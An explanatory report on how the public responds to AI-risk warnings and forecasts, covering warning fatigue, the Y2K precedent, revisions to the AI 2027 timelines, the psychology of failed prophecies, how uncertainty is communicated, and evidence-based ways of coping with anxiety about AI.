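The researchers call this alert fatigue, because the response was weakest after people had been through a long emergency. Phone movements can't show whether people had stopped noticing the alerts or were too tired to get up again. The AI equivalent might be a reader who still agrees with the tenth warning but scrolls past it.

In 2017, communication researcher Jiyeon So and colleagues published a questionnaire to measure message fatigue. It covers whether people feel they have heard too much about a topic, find the messages repetitive, and are worn out or bored by them. Nobody seems to have used it to study messages about AI risk.

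News avoidance is better documented. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. Those who did commonly said that it hurt their mood or that there was too much of it. These figures cover all news, and wars and politics probably contribute more to avoidance than AI does. They also don't measure distrust, since people may avoid a report because they expect it to be true.

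Concern about AI has mostly risen in polls since 2023, so the warnings have not caused a general loss of interest. But a minority could have tired of them even as average concern rose.

### The year 2000 problem

A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, interest or expiry dates. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the danger had been invented.

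The Y2K bug did cause some failures. For a few days the American military had trouble processing images from some of its spy satellites. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. These cases show what a date fault could do, but not how many serious failures the repairs prevented.

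The best available way to judge the Y2K repairs is to look at those who did less. The economist John Quiggin argued that countries such as Italy, and many small businesses and schools, had spent little and had not suffered noticeably more than those that spent heavily. He thought many organisations could have waited for minor faults to appear and then fixed them. Defenders of the repairs reply that countries that started late could buy software that others had already fixed, and often depended less on computers. Banks had also found faults in testing that would have disrupted payments. The work on large, connected systems was probably worth doing, but much of the checking elsewhere probably was not.

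If safety tests or a treaty prevented an AI catastrophe, the public would see the same thing as if there had been no danger. But anyone whose forecast fails can also claim that the warning worked. That claim is credible only with separate evidence, such as the date errors that engineers found in software before 2000. For AI, such evidence might be a dangerous ability that testers discovered and a company removed before release.

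### Forecasts that move both ways

The best-known AI forecast has moved later and then earlier. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their medians were later. A forecaster's median is the date they think human-level AI is equally likely to arrive before or after. Someone could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think there was a 70% chance of a later date.

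In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when he and his co-authors began writing. He also said they thought specific hypotheses were useful, so they accepted that adding detail made the story less likely to come true.

By January 2026 the team had pushed back its forecasts. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reported that the team now expected AI to program by itself in the early 2030s and had moved its horizon for superintelligence to 2034. The headline said that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. Bug.hr's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* said in its headline that he had predicted AI would destroy humanity by 2027, but in the scenario AI kills everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

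The team had helped create this misunderstanding. They chose the title, and until November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the scenario's website had no note explaining how their most likely year differed from their medians.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" earlier again, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By definition, an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using such a system for programming. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier still in August.

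The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. Until then, Kokotajlo had expected it soonest, and even he had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group based the new forecasts on work by METR, which measures AI's abilities and estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. By that estimate, the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

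These changing forecasts may look like confusion to someone who reads only the headlines, and weather research suggests that they reduce trust. Joslyn and a colleague found that people trusted a series of weather forecasts more if they were consistent. But a forecaster who ignored new evidence to look consistent would be misleading people. Because forecasts can move by years within months, it is unwise to plan a life around a single date.

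### How much a missed date proves

Suppose Ann gives a 30% chance that AI will replace human researchers by a certain date, and Ben gives 5%. A listener has no reason to trust one more than the other, so the odds that Ann's forecast is the better one start at 1 to 1. Bayes' rule says how the outcome should change them:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the outcome according to Ann ÷ chance of the outcome according to Ben)

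If the date passes without the event, the odds that Ann was nearer the truth become 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74 to 1, so the listener's confidence that she was should fall from 50% to 42%. If the event happens, the odds become 0.30 ÷ 0.05, or 6 to 1, and that confidence rises to 86%. Ann would need to miss eight unrelated forecasts like this before the odds against her exceeded ten to one.

A missed prediction should reduce trust in a forecaster more when the forecaster was more confident. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, while Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it about 6%. If Anthropic's prediction amounted to 80%, a number invented for this example, a miss would multiply a reader's odds favouring Anthropic's forecast over Redwood's by 0.20 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.21.

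The public may treat even Ann's miss as a refutation. Many people hear a probability as a yes or a no. FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning the 2016 election, and critics still called its forecast wrong after he won. Headlines also tend to leave out the probability. Listeners who forget who made which prediction may blame every missed date on "the AI experts" as a group, including those who had thought the prediction unlikely to come true.

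Extinction forecasts are also hard to judge by their track record, because nobody would be left to see that one was right. People looking back will find only misses, whether the risk was large or small. It is fairer to judge these forecasters by their predictions of earlier steps, such as how much AI speeds up research. The Redwood article expresses the wish that Anthropic had made more such predictions.

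### Believers after the date

Committed believers might react differently from the general public. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. She said aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. When neither came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, believers who had given up a great deal and supported each other then became more convinced and began seeking converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

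In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used newly opened archives to challenge almost all of this. The group had sought converts for months before the flood date, through magazines, letters and talks with local teenagers, and it broke up after the date passed. Martin soon told a magazine that she hadn't really expected aliens to pick her up, and she never defended the prophecy in the 24 books of her later teachings.

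The researchers had also influenced what they were studying. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the crucial night he openly doubted Martin's first explanation, then came back and declared that his faith was restored. She wrote the message about the cancelled flood only after that.

Kelly's evidence about conversion efforts is stronger than his evidence about private belief. Martin and her closest followers went on believing in contact with aliens, and silence about a failed prophecy may come from embarrassment rather than lost belief. Kelly found no record that Charles and Lillian Laughead, her most important followers, ever formally recanted. But later studies of a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and Jehovah's Witnesses support his main point. They found that failed predictions did not increase efforts to win converts, and sometimes reduced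 them. Some religious movements survive a failed date, although survivors are easier for historians to study than groups that disappeared.

People who fear AI therefore won't necessarily become more fanatical if 2027 passes without a disaster. Some may leave the movement, while others may drop the date but keep the general belief, as Martin did with her belief in aliens. Unlike Martin, AI forecasters publish probabilities and revise them before the deadline. They could still be tempted to say, as she did, that the disaster was averted, so a claim of successful prevention needs evidence.

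### Stating uncertainty openly

DPMC recommends being open about uncertainty and explaining why a false alarm happened. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) similarly says openness can limit scepticism. LeClerc's experiment supports this advice, since students given probabilities made better decisions and trusted the forecasts slightly more.

Admitting uncertainty seems to lower trust only slightly. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) showed 10,519 people COVID-19 statistics with or without a numerical range. The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it did not affect trust in the source. In an earlier paper, *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments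 and a test on the BBC News website, and found that giving uncertainty as numbers had only a minor effect on trust.

Some people react badly to estimates given as ranges. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that, across several studies, 25–49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In focus groups about breast screening, a range confused some less educated women and reduced their trust.

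A low probability can also discourage people from taking a sensible precaution. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, students who were told that the chance of freezing was about 17–23% salted roads less often than students who saw only the forecast temperature, even though salting was worth the cost. Someone who hears that AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone may likewise conclude that nothing will happen.

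These studies are an imperfect guide to AI. A range around a COVID-19 statistic describes measurement error, whereas Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is a personal judgement that other experts dispute. LeClerc's students also saw the result of each forecast before the next one, so they could learn how often a 30% chance came true. The public can get similar practice with AI only from forecasts of smaller and nearer events.

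## What helps people who are anxious about AI

Even an honest forecast leaves people not knowing whether AI will kill them, and some find that uncertainty very hard to live with. Therapists have well-tested treatments for anxiety in general. But nobody seems to have run a trial of these treatments on people who fear an AI catastrophe, so most of the advice comes from research on other fears.

### Reasonable fear or old anxiety

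People who worry about AI risk disagree about the nature of their distress. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) collects essays on both sides. In "Feeling Rational", Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that grief is a rational response to terrible facts. In "Here's the exit", a writer called Valentine agreed that the danger from AI was real, but thought that most people who discussed it on his forum were using intense thought to cover up an older pain. His test was that if someone's body is ready for an emergency, but their survival doesn't depend on what they do in the next few minutes, they are not seeing the situation accurately.

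Valentine's test is too strict. A woman waiting a week for a biopsy result can't change it by rushing around, but her fear is not a delusion. Yudkowsky's argument is incomplete too, because knowing that a danger is real isn't enough to decide how many hours a day to spend being afraid of it.

The dispute affects treatment. A therapist who assumes the fear is irrational may try to talk a patient out of a belief that some leading AI researchers share, while one who takes the fear entirely at face value may spend months discussing forecasts with someone who was just as worried about plane crashes last year.

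Therapists can help people who are anxious about AI without deciding how dangerous it is. Young people with cancer fear something real, and psychological help still reduces their anxiety. *Digital health interventions for psychological outcomes among adolescents and young adults* combined seven studies of help delivered online or by app and found that it reduced anxiety by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. Programmes led by an instructor worked better than self-guided ones.

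### When worry becomes a disorder

Most unease about AI is not an illness. In *‘I think I have AI anxiety’*, Blashki (2026) wrote about a patient who used those words but was not having panic attacks or describing clinical anxiety.

The recognised diagnosis closest to anxiety about AI is generalised anxiety disorder. The American psychiatric manual requires excessive worry about several things on most days for at least six months, difficulty controlling the worry, and at least three of six symptoms, such as poor sleep or muscle tension. The worry must also cause serious distress or interfere with daily life. Someone whose only worry began with Jacob Coxon's thread in September 2026 could not have met the six-month requirement by December. A doctor might instead consider adjustment disorder, which covers disproportionate or disabling distress that starts within three months of a stressful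 event.

Jo recommends measuring symptoms with standard questionnaires such as the GAD-7, which asks seven questions about the previous two weeks. Scores run from 0 to 21, and a score of 10 or more usually calls for a fuller assessment. The form doesn't ask what the person fears, so a clinician can use it without first deciding whether the fear is justified. The clinician then needs to find out about:

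- **Time:** how much of the day the worry takes up, and whether the person can stop.
- **Function:** whether daily life has suffered, and whether they are avoiding anything connected with AI.
- **Checking:** whether they keep searching for AI news to calm themselves, and how long the calm lasts.
- **Contact with reality:** whether they can imagine being wrong. A man who expects superintelligence by 2030 can usually name evidence that would change his mind. A man who is certain that an AI has singled him out and is watching him through his neighbours' phones may be psychotic and needs different treatment.

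Suicidal thoughts need urgent help whatever the answers to the other questions.

### How the main treatments would work

Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) helps people notice and test the thoughts and habits that keep them anxious. In one common exercise, a patient lists the evidence for and against a frightening thought. Jo suggests replacing the thought that AI will take a patient's whole job with the view that it may automate some tasks, while the patient's judgement and ethical responsibility remain crucial. This view is less frightening, but it could turn out to be false as AI improves. A translator reassured by it might put off retraining.

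The exercise can also fail with people who fear extinction. Spencer Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that such people have usually already weighed the evidence and concluded that the danger is serious. Asking them to weigh it again gives them nothing new.

A version of CBT that the psychologist Michel Dugas and his colleagues developed in Quebec seems better suited to AI. Its target is intolerance of uncertainty, the tendency to find not knowing unbearable even when the bad outcome is unlikely. For a man who checks AI news every hour, it might go like this:

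1. He separates worries about a present problem, such as redundancies at his firm, from worries about a possible future, such as a superintelligence killing his family. He makes a practical plan for the redundancies.
2. He lists what he does to feel more certain about the future. He reads forecasts, asks a chatbot for the odds and rings his brother for reassurance.
3. He predicts what would happen if he stopped for three days. He thinks he would miss something he needed to act on and be too anxious to work.
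4. He stops, then compares the prediction with what happened.

Greenberg described a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend constantly checks the weather and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns only that flying is safe *if he checks*. Someone who checks AI news to feel safe may stay anxious for the same reason. He can test his belief about checking with a therapist, and they can learn something from the test even if they disagree about superintelligence.

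Therapists who use acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) help people live with frightening thoughts rather than try to remove them. A father who thinks "AI will kill my children" while reading them a bedtime story would practise telling himself "I am having the thought that AI will kill my children". This exercise, called defusion, is meant to put some distance between him and the thought. He then carries on reading, because being a good father matters to him even when he is anxious.

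Acceptance in this sense differs from fatalism. Greenberg compared it to the attitude of a seriously ill patient who accepts that they will probably die but still does everything that might improve their chances. He thought such a patient might act more effectively than one who spent their energy denying the danger.

Limiting news is simpler. Jo advises patients to choose a few reliable sources, set a time limit and avoid searching before bed or when they feel most anxious. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. He guessed that at least 97% of the time, checking a stressful article only reminds people of a danger they already knew about. People who work on AI policy need more news than that, but they can still decide in advance when and where to get it.

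### What trials have shown

There is good evidence that cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT) helps people with anxiety. In 2018, Joseph Carpenter and colleagues combined 41 trials in which 2,843 people with anxiety and related disorders received either CBT or a placebo, such as a dummy pill or supportive conversation. CBT reduced the main symptoms by 0.56 standard deviations more than the placebo did. This means that a randomly chosen person who had CBT would have milder symptoms than a randomly chosen person who had the placebo about 65% of the time.

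There is less evidence for the version of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) that targets uncertainty. In a trial that Robert Ladouceur, Dugas and colleagues published in 2000, 20 of 26 patients no longer had generalised anxiety disorder after treatment. The comparison group was on a waiting list, so some of the benefit may have come from a therapist's attention. In a 2012 trial, Joanna Arch and colleagues randomly assigned 128 people with anxiety disorders to CBT or acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT), and both groups improved by similar amounts.

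There is less evidence that limiting news helps. In 2018 the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues studied about 2,700 American Facebook users and paid some of them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Those who did felt slightly better, by about 0.09 standard deviations, but knew less about the news. They also gave up much more than news, so the benefit of only reading fewer frightening articles could be larger or smaller.

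None of these trials concerned AI, and Jo says that studies of treatment for AI anxiety are limited. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* studied AI as a way to deliver therapy, and its 90 young adults had general anxiety symptoms rather than anxiety about AI specifically.

In *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, Gökmen and Demir Gökmen randomly assigned people awaiting planned surgery to a short, structured conversation about AI-related information or to a supportive conversation of the same length. The first group reported less anxiety and a stronger sense of control just before surgery. But people knew which conversation they had received, and nobody measured whether the effect lasted. The result also may not apply to people anxious about superintelligence, which is a less immediate worry than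 an upcoming operation.

### Advice from therapists in autumn 2026

Therapists gave journalists plenty of advice after the September warnings, most of it inexpensive and harmless. Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported suggestions from three specialists. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association recommended trying free chatbots or an introductory course, and asking friends for support. The psychiatrist Tracy Foose suggested walking outdoors and solving a physical problem, such as tidying a garage. The psychologist Thea Gallagher encourages patients to make things.

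On CBS News, Jenny Matthews recommended a grounding exercise for physical symptoms such as a tight chest. The person names five things they can see, four they can feel, three they can hear, two they can smell and one they can taste. Thriveworks suggested writing down every feeling about AI.

| Advice | Source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Limit AI news | CBS News, Jo | Indirect: leaving Facebook slightly improved well-being |
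| Exercise | Infobae, Jo | Small trials found fewer symptoms in people with anxiety disorders |
| Learn about AI or try using it | Infobae, Jo | People who understand AI better report less anxiety, but this is only a correlation |
| See other people | Infobae, Jo | Mostly correlations between social support and better mental health |
| Write down feelings | Thriveworks | Many trials on other kinds of distress, with a very small average benefit |
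| Name things you can see, feel and hear | CBS News | Little research on this exercise by itself |
| Make or mend something | Infobae | Resembles a proven treatment for depression; untested for AI anxiety |

More than other advice, learning about AI is likely to help with some worries and not others. Someone who is nervous about using a chatbot will probably feel better after asking it for a recipe, but someone who fears superintelligence may feel worse after seeing how capable the chatbot is. In Scientific American's *‘AI Anxiety’ Is on the Rise*, the psychologist Sanae Okamoto pointed out that people have feared new technologies before and that many of the worst predictions did not come true. That may calm someone who assumed their fear was unusual, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

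The psychologist Yuxin Sun suggested in The Week that people ask themselves what they will not outsource to AI. The question suits people who fear losing their purpose. Jo recommends meaning-centred psychotherapy to help patients find value in their relationships and responsibilities as well as their work. The psychiatrist William Breitbart developed this therapy for people with advanced cancer, and in trials their sense of meaning and quality of life improved.

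### Whether action relieves anxiety

Activists often say that action cures anxiety, and some people's experience supports them. The animation artist Kat Lyons, who feared that AI would end their career, told Scientific American that being involved in a union had made them feel more secure and hopeful. Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk and other global problems, and some said their anxiety had fallen once they started work. A couple of them complained that the survey had no option for saying that the work had improved their mental health.

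Climate research partly supports this claim. In 2022, Sarah Schwartz and colleagues published a survey of 284 American students aged 18 to 35. Among students who took little collective action, such as joining a campaign, those who had more trouble sleeping or concentrating because of climate change tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among students who took more collective action. Individual action, such as saving energy at home, did not detectably change the link. Collective action did not detectably weaken the link between climate anxiety and symptoms of general anxiety, so the study supports a claim about depression better than the activists' claim about anxiety.

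People who respond actively to a threat can also be more distressed. In 2012 the psychologist Maria Ojala reported on how 293 Swedish 12-year-olds coped with climate change. Those who concentrated on what they could do about it were more engaged with the environment but had more negative feelings, apparently because they also worried more. Children who played down the danger were less engaged.

A third way of coping, which Ojala calls meaning-focused coping, was to find reasons for hope without denying the problem, for example by trusting scientists and environmental groups to make progress. Children who used it more were both happier and more engaged. Among the children who concentrated most on solving the problem, those who also used meaning-focused coping had fewer negative feelings. An adult campaigning on AI might cope similarly by remembering that other people are working on the problem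 too. However, Ojala surveyed the children only once, so cheerful children may simply have found it easier to be hopeful.

Both studies have this problem, because people who already feel better are more likely to act. Suppose 100 people are worried about AI, 50 of them mildly and 50 so badly that they can hardly get out of bed. Twenty of the mildly worried people and five of the others join a campaign, which has no effect on anyone's mood. A researcher would find that 80% of the campaigners were mildly worried, compared with 40% of those who didn't join, and might conclude that campaigning had helped. The gap would grow if the most exhausted campaigners left before the researcher surveyed them.

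Experiments avoid this problem, but few exist. The psychologists Malte Klar and Tim Kasser asked some students to write to their college's dining service about ethical matters, such as fair trade food, and others to write about matters such as taste. The students who wrote about ethics felt more alive and energetic afterwards. This small political act had a real effect, but nobody knows whether it lasted more than a few minutes, and the students were not especially distressed to begin with.

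Better evidence comes from behavioural activation, a treatment for depression in which patients schedule activities they used to enjoy or value, even if they expect to get nothing from them. In a British trial of 440 adults with depression, published in 2016, it worked about as well as CBT. Greenberg cited this kind of treatment in arguing that people who feel hopeless about AI should start doing something. For many of them that could be seeing friends or playing football, since the treatment doesn't depend on the activity affecting the world's problems.

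Too much activism can also cause distress. When the education researcher Paul Gorski interviewed 30 American racial justice activists who had burned out, they blamed conflict with fellow activists as well as the emotional strain of the cause. Because all 30 had burned out, the interviews can't show how common burnout is, but they suggest that joining a supportive group may help more than joining a hostile one.

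### Advice from people who work on AI risk

Greenberg's survey gives some idea of how people who work on global dangers fare. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Sixty-eight percent had trouble switching off from work, 59% had experienced burnout, 54% reported anxiety or worry, and 22% reported a fear of death. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder, but 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The respondents chose to take part, and some worked on animal welfare rather than AI.

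Existential risk may not be the main cause of distress among people who work in AI safety. A reader of *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, a forum post about a survey, pointed out that young academics report similar problems. In one international survey, 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving science because of their mental health. Another reader replied that AI safety is better funded, so similar rates of distress might mean the subject itself is unusually distressing. But many people in the field live on fellowships that last a few months and must keep applying for new ones. If insecure work is the cause, longer contracts may help more than therapists who understand superintelligence.

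The post's author wanted a network of therapists who know the field. A professional coach replied that plenty of therapists and coaches were already available, but that in nearly five years only about a dozen people from the wider community had approached the coach outside conferences. Cost, embarrassment or lack of time may be keeping people away, and adding more therapists would not solve any of these problems.

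Much of the community's advice is about pacing. Anna Salamon, in an essay summarised by Scammell and DivineMango, argued that people can sensibly neglect their health and pleasures during a short emergency, but that AI is not that kind of emergency for most of them. Someone escaping a fire can miss a night's sleep, but someone working for five years to get a treaty needs to sleep regularly. *Freaking out about x-risk doesn't help*, by a member of PauseAI US, calls for sustained effort instead of constant panic, and warns that some exhausted campaigners begin to see an upside to dying.

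Mowshowitz (2023), in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, told readers to keep living a normal life, partly because it is good for them and partly because the world may survive. In "A Way to Be Okay", Duncan Sabien advised people to judge themselves by whether they did their best, since no individual controls the outcome. This advice resembles acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) and may help with guilt. People who already think doing their best means working every waking hour might need Salamon's advice first.

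These writers have been anxious about AI themselves, which makes their advice easier for other worried people to accept. But most of the advice rests on personal experience, and people whose methods failed are less likely to write essays about them.

### What a warning can contain

Researchers and journalists can also try to cause less needless distress. No experiment has tested which wording of an AI warning does this, so the evidence for each of the following elements is indirect.

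- **An action and an honest account of its chances.** This has the best support, but mainly as a way to make people more willing to act. The surgery trial offers a hint that clear information can also reduce anxiety.
- **Whose estimate it is, and over what period.** Studies of other statistics suggest that stating uncertainty costs little trust. Some readers may still find a range more worrying than a single number.
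- **Which systems are dangerous.** A reader who misses Evan Hubinger's remark that present models pose a low risk may become afraid of the chatbot on their phone. Such a remark takes one line, though nobody has measured its effect on fear.
- **People who are coping or working on the problem.** Ojala's findings support this, and so does research on suicide prevention, in which stories about people who got through a crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable readers.
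- **Where to get help.** A helpline number is useful to the few people in serious trouble. Whether it makes other readers feel better or worse about AI is unknown.

People can do all of this without understating the danger. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can give that figure, say that other experts disagree, name the law she wants passed and admit that it might not be enough.
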